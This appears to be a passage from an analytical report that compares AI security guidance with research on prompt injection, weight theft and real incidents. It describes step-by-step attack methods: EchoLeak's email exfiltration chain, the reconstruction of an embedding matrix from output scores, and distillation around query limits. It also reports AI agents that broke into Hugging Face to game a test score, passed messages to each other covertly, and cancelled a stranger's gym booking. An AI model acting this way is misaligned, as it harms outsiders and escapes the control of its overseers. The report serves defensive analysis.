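*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another large competition, with results that look much more reassuring. The competition was open to the public, and its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack agents built on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

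Nasr and colleagues mostly counted how often an attacker could eventually find something that worked. Dziemian and colleagues counted single attempts, including clumsy ones. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 92%.

Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are harder to attack than others and attackers learn from their failures. But the calculation shows why a rate of 0.5% may be acceptable for an agent that encounters hostile text once a year but not for one that reads thousands of emails from strangers. It also supports David C's advice to log failed tool calls, because most attackers will fail many times before they succeed.

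In most of the scenarios, the competition also required the agent to hide what it had done. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about a contract deadline as read, left it out of its summary and mentioned nothing unusual to the user. A person who checked only the final answer would have missed this. The result supports the agencies' 2026 recommendation to compare agents' reports with system logs.

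### Designs that limit the damage

Other researchers assume that injections will sometimes succeed and try to limit what they can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose six ways to make it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a consequential action once an agent has read it.

| Pattern | What the designer restricts |
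|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses all its tool calls before it reads any outside data |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools |
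| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside data |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer |

Suppose someone asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the agent commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to the boss's address. Hidden text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or open another file, but it can still change what the email says.

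The recruiter's system from David C's example has a similar weakness under map-reduce. An isolated model reads each CV and answers yes or no, so one applicant's hidden sentence can't affect other applicants or send their details elsewhere. The sentence may still change that applicant's answer from no to yes, which was the aim of the fraud.

These patterns are better specified than anything the agencies have published on the subject. An inspector could read the code and check whether the software makes its plan before it reads outside data. Most of the patterns would count as adapted provisions, because they apply isolation and least privilege to a new kind of program.

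Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their proposal with ten worked examples, from customer service to medical diagnosis. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, which fits the agencies' advice to use agents for narrow, low-risk tasks. They are more cautious than the agencies about relying on human approval, because tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

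### CaMeL and its cost

CaMeL is a working system that combines two of these patterns. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model without tools handles outside text. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that breaks a security policy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks.

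In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested several agents working together. They divided the AgentDojo tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator, which receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. They attacked each model 949 times in each arrangement.

*Attack success with several agents, as measured by Peters-Gill and colleagues*

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-agent CaMeL |
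|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that succeeded in the middle column had the same cause, which a separate demonstration illustrates. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent read the database, which contained a hidden instruction, and the orchestrator included the resulting text in its message to the notification agent. Each agent followed CaMeL's rules, but the notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

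The six agencies' 2026 advice to divide work among agents does not specify what an agent that reads outside text may pass to other agents, and the demonstration shows that this matters. Multi-agent CaMeL addresses this by sending instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instruction "send the provided content to the recipient", and software inserts the content later.

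Adding CaMeL's protection to each agent reduced the success rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The multi-agent version reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the model had to write its program before seeing the data. For example, if a file was missing, the program might have no step for looking elsewhere.

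A company using a strong model faces a difficult trade-off: with CaMeL, it would complete about 14 fewer tasks in every 100 to prevent attacks that succeeded at most 1.5% of the time without it. However, those attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Nasr and colleagues' results show that a low success rate on such a benchmark can mean little. Peters-Gill and colleagues make the same point about GPT-5.5's score of zero.

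It also applies to CaMeL's own zeros. CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because hidden text never reaches the model that chooses the actions. But Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the software can miss some indirect ways outside data influences a value. They also tested CaMeL without any security policies, so an attacker could still alter the content of an approved message or influence which of the planned steps the agent took. Their test is not an independent replication, because Ilia Shumailov helped develop CaMeL and co-authored the new test.

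The results support the general direction of the agencies' advice since 2023, when they asked for "appropriate restrictions to the possible actions" of AI components. The results also show that a designer has to know which restrictions to choose, and that one wrong detail can let an attack through.

### Whether vague wording was honest

A defender of the agencies could reply that they wrote vaguely because no reliable control existed. This has some merit, because if they had told every provider in 2023 to install a detector for adversarial inputs, compliance would have been easy to check but the detectors would have been largely useless against a capable attacker. The agencies' wording, "could include", was arguably closer to the evidence than a firm instruction would have been.

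But a reader can't tell from "appropriate checks" that no known check is reliable, and may assume that a competent engineer would know which one to choose. NSA and its partners were more candid in 2025, when they said it was impractical to prescribe precise methods for filtering poisoned web data. So was David C, who wrote that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. A reader of either statement would know to plan for defences to fail.

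The agencies could also have said more with the knowledge available at the time. Researchers had been publishing detector failures since 2017. Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in April 2023, seven months before the first guidelines, but nobody had tested it properly then, so leaving it out was defensible. The omission is harder to defend in the 2026 document on agents, which appeared almost a year after Beurer-Kellner and colleagues described six patterns with worked examples.

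Even if the agencies are unsure which control is right, they could write an actionable provision by specifying a test instead. For example, they could ask suppliers to let skilled attackers who know a defence's design try to break it, then publish the number of attempts and successes. Nasr and colleagues recommend much the same. An inspector could check the published result even if the defence performed badly.

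Some of the agencies' advice has little experimental evidence for or against it. The experiments on prompt injection don't test whether comparing an agent's "active objectives" with approved ones would catch a hijacked agent, or whether lowering its trust score would limit the damage.

### Laboratory attacks and the open web

A successful laboratory attack shows that the attack can work, but it doesn't measure how often anyone uses it. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Souly and colleagues controlled the training data themselves, so they didn't have to get a document into a real company's dataset.

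Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that people had put on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 copy of the public web and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Injections found through two other search services brought the total to 15,387, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

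Many of the injections weren't attacks in the usual sense. In the October 2025 copy, roughly 81% came from the site's own operator. Across the full collection, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation.

Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained injections. Compliance with the injections reached 8% for smaller models when they received a page as plain text, but fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the software preserved the page's structure. Preserving the structure is an easy precaution that the agencies could recommend, although nobody in this study tried to get around it.

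The count probably misses the most capable attackers. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", but many of the successful injections in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine office notes. The search also covered only public pages and server responses, so it left out private email, which the mailbox agent in the agencies' example would read.

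## Protecting model weights

The attacks in those experiments leave the model with its owner, but someone who steals the weights can use the model without the owner's filters or monitoring, and the owner can't recall the copy. Weights also look like the best candidate for AI-specific content in the joint guidance, since ordinary software has nothing quite like them, though the ways of stealing and guarding them may not be new.

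### The agencies' advice in 2023 and 2024

In their 2023 guidelines, the NCSC and its partners distinguished two ways to copy a model, directly by acquiring the weights or indirectly by querying the service that runs it. They recommended "standard cyber security best practices" against direct access, and elsewhere in the guidelines they counted model theft among "standard cyber security attacks". By their own account, their advice on stolen weights was existing security advice applied to a new kind of asset. They also asked for "controls on the query interface" to prevent indirect access, but did not name any.

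NSA and its partners gave weights a heading of their own in 2024, with three recommendations:

- Harden the interfaces through which people and programs reach the weights, for example by returning only the data a task needs.
- Protect the storage hardware, for example by disabling communication features it doesn't use.
- "Aggressively isolate" the storage, for example in a vault or a separate restricted zone.

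The document also recommends two-person control and encryption, with the keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. It recommends archiving an encrypted copy of each release and storing the keys separately. An inspector could check most of these measures, which is a clear improvement on the 2023 guidance.

One option the agencies suggest is storing the weights themselves "using an HSM" (hardware security module). This is puzzling because such modules normally hold keys, which may be only 32 bytes long, while the weights of a leading model can fill terabytes. The agencies may have meant only that the module should hold the key to the encrypted weights. That is practical, but the weights still have to be decrypted whenever the model runs.

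### RAND's list of attacks

RAND, a US research organisation, studied the theft of weights in far more detail in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and 6 government security specialists. They then listed possible attack vectors, or routes to the weights. They kept a route if they found evidence of real-world use, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. The experts also rated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company.

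The final list has 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The last column below is this reference's own estimate of how many would also threaten any other valuable file.

| RAND's category | Vectors | Example | Would threaten any valuable file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that nobody has updated | 4 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | 4 |
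| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking the encryption behind it | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten, less secure copy | 3 |
| AI-specific | 5 | Copying a model through its answers | 2 or 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable | 3 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre | 7 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier's software | 3 |
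| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | 5 |
| Total | 38 | | 35 or 36 |

Even in the AI-specific category, two of the five routes are related to ordinary attacks. RAND calls exploiting flaws in machine-learning software a subset of ordinary attacks, and compromising the machine-learning supply chain a variation on ordinary supply-chain attacks.

A third route, prompt-triggered code execution, is harder to classify because it requires a language model but can be used to steal any file within reach. MathGPT, an application that turned users' questions into Python code, let an attacker use a crafted question to reach its environment variables, where programs often keep secret keys. Only the last two routes, model extraction and model distillation, require the target to be a model.

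So at least 92% of the routes would apply to any valuable file. This figure counts kinds of attack, not how often attackers use them. RAND also left out attacks unlikely to lead to theft, such as data poisoning, so the figure doesn't measure AI security as a whole.

RAND's analysis isn't fully independent of the agencies' advice. RAND contributed to the 2023 guidelines and published an interim version of its own report that year. In 2024, NSA and its partners explained the value of weights in nearly the same words as RAND. RAND and the agencies probably agree in part because they drew on the same work.

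### Five security levels

RAND's researchers used the ratings to define five security levels, each including everything in the levels below it. They generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack it prevents.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, least privilege, access logs |
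| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that makes copying difficult; approval by several people |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output rate; four independent layers of security |
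| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

The first level is ordinary security practice, and RAND describes the second as mainly fundamentals and current best practice, applied without gaps. The experts largely agreed on these two levels but disagreed much more about the top ones. Some thought the third level's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

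Seven measures across the levels are meant to make the model itself more resilient. One is detecting adversarial inputs, which has mostly failed against attackers who adapt. RAND acknowledges that it is very uncertain how effective many AI-specific measures are. By contrast, the experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-implemented security foundations are important, which supports the agencies' decision to start there.

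They agreed just as strongly on confidential computing as the next step. It uses special hardware to protect data while a program is working on it, which encrypted storage does not do. In mid-2024 RAND considered it feasible in the near term but not ready for production.

### What is peculiar to weights

A company can keep a backup offline, but it earns money from a model only while the model is answering questions. To serve many customers without interruption, the company usually loads the weights on many machines that are connected, at least indirectly, to the internet. At RAND's fifth level, weights stay on an isolated network "except for production use", and RAND says more research is needed before a model in use could meet that level. Its researchers didn't think anyone could reach it in 2024.

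Size, on the other hand, helps the defender. Weights are large but answers are small, so the owner can limit how fast data leaves the machines without stopping the service. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to copy them is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 1 gigabit per second, 8 × 10¹² / 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
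- At 10 megabits per second, 8 × 10¹² / 10⁷ = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

An intruder could finish the first copy overnight, before anyone looked at an alert. The second would take more than a week, during which the security team could notice unusual traffic and cut it off.

The lowest workable limit depends on the number of customers. If an answer arrives at 50 tokens per second and a token takes about five bytes, each customer needs 2,000 bits per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would allow about 5,000 answers at once, ignoring the overhead of sending them. A service producing 500,000 answers at once would need 1 gigabit per second, which brings the copying time back to 2.2 hours if the intruder can use the whole connection. An intruder who used only 1% of it to avoid attention would again need 9.3 days, but the security team would have to spot a 1% change in traffic.

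This may help explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some said they were extremely useful and had almost no side effects, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. Both groups could be right if they had different services in mind.

Keeping the weights at many sites also weakens the limit. An intruder who controlled 20 sites, each limited to 10 megabits per second, could copy a twentieth of the file from each and finish in about 11 hours. The owner needs to limit total traffic as well as traffic from each site.

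None of the three 2024 recommendations on weights mentions limiting outbound traffic. Such a limit would count as an adapted provision, since a bank could protect a very large customer database in the same way. It would also be easy to make actionable, because an inspector could try to send out a large test file and time the transfer.

### Anthropic's use of traffic limits

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it introduced limits on outbound traffic, which it called "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". It announced them on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The limits were among more than 100 security controls, many of which, the company said, follow the best practices of other security-conscious organisations. In its fuller report, Anthropic described four of the main additions and called only the traffic limits "a more unique,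 experimental control".

One company with a strong interest in protecting its weights spent most of its effort on familiar measures, such as allowing only approved programs to run on employees' computers, and singled out one control as unusual.

Anthropic also shows how a company can put the agencies' phrase "two-person control" into practice. An employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. An auditor could compare the record of approvals with the record of access.

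The limits were unfinished in May 2025. Anthropic expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected, but its announcement gives no figure for the rate. Setting the limits had already helped Anthropic by forcing it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

Even a very low limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, or an intruder from using the model where it is. An intruder who can run programs where the weights are stored may also be able to shrink them first. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4 would reduce the 9.3 days to about 2.3, though it would also reduce the model's quality somewhat. Anthropic also excluded nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the threats these protections were meant to withstand.

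Limiting bandwidth does not protect small secrets, because a 100-kilobyte file of source code takes less than a tenth of a second to send at 10 megabits per second. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers such secrets, which it defines as the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Someone can pass one on in a short conversation. RAND considers them harder to protect than weights because they are spread across documents, code and people's memories, and it lists 44 ways to steal them. Here too, the measures at the lower levels closely match industry best practice.

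### Work on stronger protection

The main effort since 2025 has been to make RAND's upper security levels achievable. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write a technical roadmap and a standard for the fifth level, with more than 50 participants, including AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers. RAND had warned that some of the changes could take years because they affect how companies build data centres.

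For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth. RAND had recommended developing a similar module in 2024, so a company that took the agencies' "using an HSM" literally would still have been looking for a suitable product in 2026. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, but the paper does not identify either hardware project as matching the company's services.

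Government advice is also getting more specific. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's August alert, reports that NIST has published a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres. NIST has also renamed its planned overlays the Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems and lists model weights among the components they will cover.

### Copying a model through its answers

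Securing the storage that holds a model's weights does not prevent model extraction, because the attacker only sends queries to the model. In a 2024 experiment that RAND cites, researchers recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through the ordinary query interface. An embedding matrix is the part of a language model that links tokens to the lists of numbers the model works with internally.

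A little algebra shows how such an attack can work. In its last step, a typical language model turns an internal list h of d numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

Here z is the list of scores and W is a matrix with one row for each token and d columns. Each question produces a different h and so a different z. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 4,000, each z contains 100,000 scores, but they all come from only 4,000 numbers. An attacker who can see the scores proceeds as follows:

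1. Ask a few more than 4,000 varied questions and record every list of scores.
2. Check how many of the lists are independent. After 4,000, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals d.
3. Use the independent lists to reconstruct W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

In this example W contains 400 million numbers, which would be only 0.04% of a model with a trillion weights. The attacker couldn't run the model with W alone. The earlier layers don't have this simple form, so they are much harder to recover. RAND's experts disagreed about whether attackers could extract a whole model, with opinions ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

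Returning words without scores makes this attack much harder, so the 2024 advice to return "only the minimal data required for the task" helps. An inspector can also see what the interface returns. But the agencies muddle the reason for the advice by saying it aims to inhibit "model inversion", a term that the source they cited in 2023 uses for reconstructing training data, not weights.

Hiding the scores does little against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. This doesn't reveal the original weights, but the attacker doesn't need them because the new model imitates the old one's behaviour. Every customer pays for answers, so the attacker's questions can look much like those of a busy customer.

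RAND's third level includes a limit on queries from the same credentials. Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 queries a day and a distiller wants a million answers. Collecting them would take almost three years with one account but only a day with 1,000 accounts. So the provider also has to work out which accounts belong together, for example from shared payment details or similar sequences of questions. A limit strict enough to stop distillation through a single account might also drive away large customers.

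The 2023 phrase "controls on the query interface" could mean hiding scores, limiting accounts or looking for groups of accounts. These don't all stop the same attack, and the phrase doesn't help a provider choose among them. In 2024 NSA and its partners asked operators to monitor for attempts to "aggregate inference responses", which at least describes what a distiller does, but they didn't say what pattern should raise an alarm. A provider could find that pattern by giving testers a fixed budget and a set of ordinary accounts, then measuring how good a copy they can make before anyone notices.

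## What went wrong in real incidents

Experiments and lists of attacks show what someone could do to an AI system. Incidents help show whether the systems that organisations actually run fail through ordinary weaknesses, AI-specific ones or both. They also help readers judge whether following the guidance in force at the time would probably have prevented the harm, or at least reduced it.

### Collections of incidents

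A large collection of incidents classified by cause would be the best evidence, but the main collections serve other purposes. MITRE ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks that the agencies cite, uses its case studies to illustrate methods, and it mixes real incidents with researchers' exercises. The OECD's incident monitor is based on news reports. Its entry on the gym-booking agent discussed below, *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and classifies the incident by the harm to other users, not by which control was missing.

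METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has gathered dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR now wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones.

One recent disclosure gives the total number of runs as well as the number that went wrong. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models in July 2026. In 10 of the runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions in all. The 8% figure comes from one task under test conditions, so it doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary use.

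### Seven cases

Without a suitable collection, the next best thing is to code a few well-known cases individually.

*Seven cases, 2024 to 2026 (this reference's own coding)*

| Case | Way in | AI-specific element | Advice then in force | Would following it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's database, January 2025 | A database open to the internet without a password | None | Access controls | Yes, prevented |
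| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | An email that the assistant retrieved | Indirect prompt injection | Input checks; restrictions on actions | Probably not, since Microsoft had both and the attack got past them |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen access tokens | None | Least privilege; protection of credentials | Probably limited |
| Malicious shared model files | Code that runs when someone opens the file | None, apart from the file being a model | Scanning and isolating imported models | Isolation would have limited most of the harm |
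| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Exposed credentials and software flaws | Agents attacked an outsider in pursuit of a test score | Isolation; monitoring; automatic restriction of agents | Probably, if staff had acted on early alerts |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations, July 2026 | Weak passwords and similar basic techniques | Uncertain | Isolation | Probably prevented |
| Gym-booking agent, August 2026 | A missing permission check | The agent removed a stranger to advance its user | Human approval; access controls at the gym | Yes, on either side |

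In six of the seven cases, the intruder got in through a conventional security weakness. But in at least two of those six, the weakness was exploited only because an AI agent pursued its goal in a way its user or developer didn't intend. Classifying incidents only by how the intruder got in would hide the agent's role.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database without a password, so anyone who found its address could reach it. Outside researchers saw more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats, and DeepSeek closed the database after they reported it. The 2023 guidelines recommended only "appropriate" access controls, but leaving out a password fails that standard on any reading, so the vague wording did little harm here.

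Drift was a chat assistant that companies put on their websites and connected to their customer records in Salesforce. Intruders stole the tokens for those connections and used them to read records at more than 700 organisations. They didn't have to manipulate the assistant, and tokens from any other product with the same access would have been just as useful to them. Customers couldn't have prevented a theft from their supplier, but tokens with narrower access would have exposed fewer records.

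Malicious model files are a continuing risk rather than a single incident. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the software firm JFrog flagged around 100 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. About half could hijack objects on a user's device, although security researchers may have uploaded some of them as tests. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, also used a crafted model file to run code on Hugging Face's own systems. The 2023 advice to scan imported models, open them in isolation and treat them as untrusted code was right for this risk. Isolation is more dependable than scanning, because a scanner can find only what it was built to recognise.

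In the Anthropic case, three of the company's models got into three organisations' production systems during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. *Every credential was a read*, from Delinea, a company that sells access controls, mentions techniques as basic as weak passwords. If the agents mistook real systems for test targets, they were doing roughly what the testers had asked, and the main failure was the configuration. The 2024 document already recommended running models in hardened containers or virtual machines, behind firewalls with lists of permitted destinations. A test environment built that way would probably have kept the agents away from all three organisations. The organisations' weak passwords were also an ordinary security failure.

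### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching that employee's email, chats and files. In June 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, published a way for an outsider to steal this material by sending a single email:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. They read as if meant for a person and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection filter lets them through.
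2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents on the subject.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model puts confidential details from those documents into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image through a Microsoft service, which passes the address, with the details in it, to the attacker's server.

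EchoLeak doesn't require the employee to click anything or even open the email. Researchers found it in a deployed product, and there are no known victims. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions, in line with the agencies' 2024 advice to validate and sanitise inputs. Aim Labs got past it by rewording the instructions, much as testers did with other filters in laboratory experiments. Following the advice more diligently would probably have made little difference.

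The 2023 provision on restricting what AI components can do fits the case better. It concerned components that "trigger actions", though, and displaying an answer hardly looks like an action, since Copilot only wrote text and the browser did the rest. Microsoft had restricted the display anyway, by having Copilot remove outside links and images from its answers and by letting the browser load images only from approved addresses. Aim Labs got past the first control with a less common way of writing links, and past the second by going through Microsoft services on the approved list. An inspector could have found both controls in place without noticing the gaps.

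David C's rule, which the NCSC published six months later, would have gone further by limiting Copilot to the sender's privileges while it processed the sender's email. Copilot then couldn't have read internal documents, but it also couldn't have used the company's price list to help an employee answer a customer's email. Companies buy such assistants largely for tasks like this.

Existing procedures worked well once Aim Labs had reported the flaw. It received an ordinary identifier, CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft could protect every customer at once because it runs the service. This supports the view from the 2022 workshop that AI vulnerabilities can go through the usual reporting channels. However, the repair fixed one chain of weaknesses, and outsiders can still put instructions in emails.

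### The OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents got onto the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

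Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it reported the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes it to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July. The damage to customers appears to have been small. According to the company's later summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the test.

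For Hugging Face, this was mostly a conventional breach. The company called the individual weaknesses familiar and listed unsafe processing of datasets, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Servers that run code hidden in a stranger's upload are an old problem, although Hugging Face had earlier described the data pipeline as a place where AI platforms are "uniquely exposed". Some of the flaws were previously unknown, so there was no update to fix them. Narrower access and shorter-lived credentials would have limited what the agents could do once inside.

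The number of attempts was less familiar. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere, and its staff had to find the successful path among them. They first tried commercial AI models, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The team then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Having such a model ready is a sensible precaution that an ordinary incident response plan wouldn't include.

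The AI-specific part of the incident is why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts much of the blame on test tasks that were impossible or close to it. There were 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

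The agents had worked out answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained those answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Hugging Face, which could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning, had inferred they wanted to steal the solutions. The attack gained the agents nothing, and it was specification gaming under either explanation.

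Both the agents and OpenAI's containment of them seem to have failed. OpenAI had told the agents to exploit particular pieces of software, and some noted in their own reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably beyond their task, then carried on. In SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*, an interviewee named Webb disputes that the agents misbehaved, arguing that OpenAI told them to attack and only misjudged how well it had contained them.

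The May 2026 document on agents was in force by then, and OpenAI's environment would have appeared to meet some of it. The agents ran in isolated containers with restricted direct internet access, and security staff received alerts. A simple inspection could easily have missed the weakness, because the agents reached the internet through a permitted internal service. The NCSC's four levels of network access, published in August, would help only if the inspector also tested what each permitted service could reach.

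A better case for the guidance comes from the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's own chronology contains several warnings:

- On 26 May, agents got onto the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team also noticed them exchanging messages.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
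- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the package service. They rebuilt it and removed the exposed credentials, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The leaders handling the July outage didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. In May the six agencies had recommended "trigger-action protocols that automatically restrict agent permissions when unexpected behaviour emerges". The agencies didn't define unexpected behaviour, but an agent probing the network would meet any reasonable definition. If OpenAI had cut off the runs on 27 June and kept them off until it understood what had happened, it would probably have prevented the intrusion.

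Other advice in the document would have helped less. The agencies wanted each agent to have its own credentials, while OpenAI's agents shared one credential. Separate credentials would have hindered the first exchanges of messages in May, but by July the agents had found a way to leave messages without a credential. Human approval for high-impact actions, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended again in its response on 24 July, depends on someone having foreseen the action. OpenAI hadn't set up an approval step for attacking other companies because it thought the agents couldn't do this.

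The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks, but the same document recommends testing agents for dangerous abilities before deployment. A developer can't follow both recommendations, because testing an agent's ability to break into computers is plainly not low-risk. The agencies also don't say how much more isolation a dangerous test needs.

OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software from its public products and found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. If OpenAI's finding is right, the incident is a poor guide to how often its customers' agents would do something similar.

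### The gym-booking agent

An Australian man named Andrew asked OpenClaw, a free program that lets a model carry out tasks, to book a popular morning class at his gym. OpenClaw, using Anthropic's Claude as its model, found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew then turned to another class, for which he was fourth on the waiting list.

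Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* quotes the agent as saying that the system had "zero authorization checks" on cancelling other people's reservations. The agent said it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already". Andrew asked it to reverse the cancellation, but it couldn't.

Accounts of his request differ. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him up, while Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that he asked whether it could. The agent therefore either did what he asked by means he hadn't approved, or removed a stranger from the list when he had only asked a question.

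The Australian Signals Directorate responded by repeating its rule about low-risk tasks. Andrew could reasonably have thought he was following it, because booking a gym class is a very low-risk task and suppliers advertise assistants for such errands. The risk came from what the agent could access, and Andrew would not have identified it beforehand, even by applying the agency's rule.

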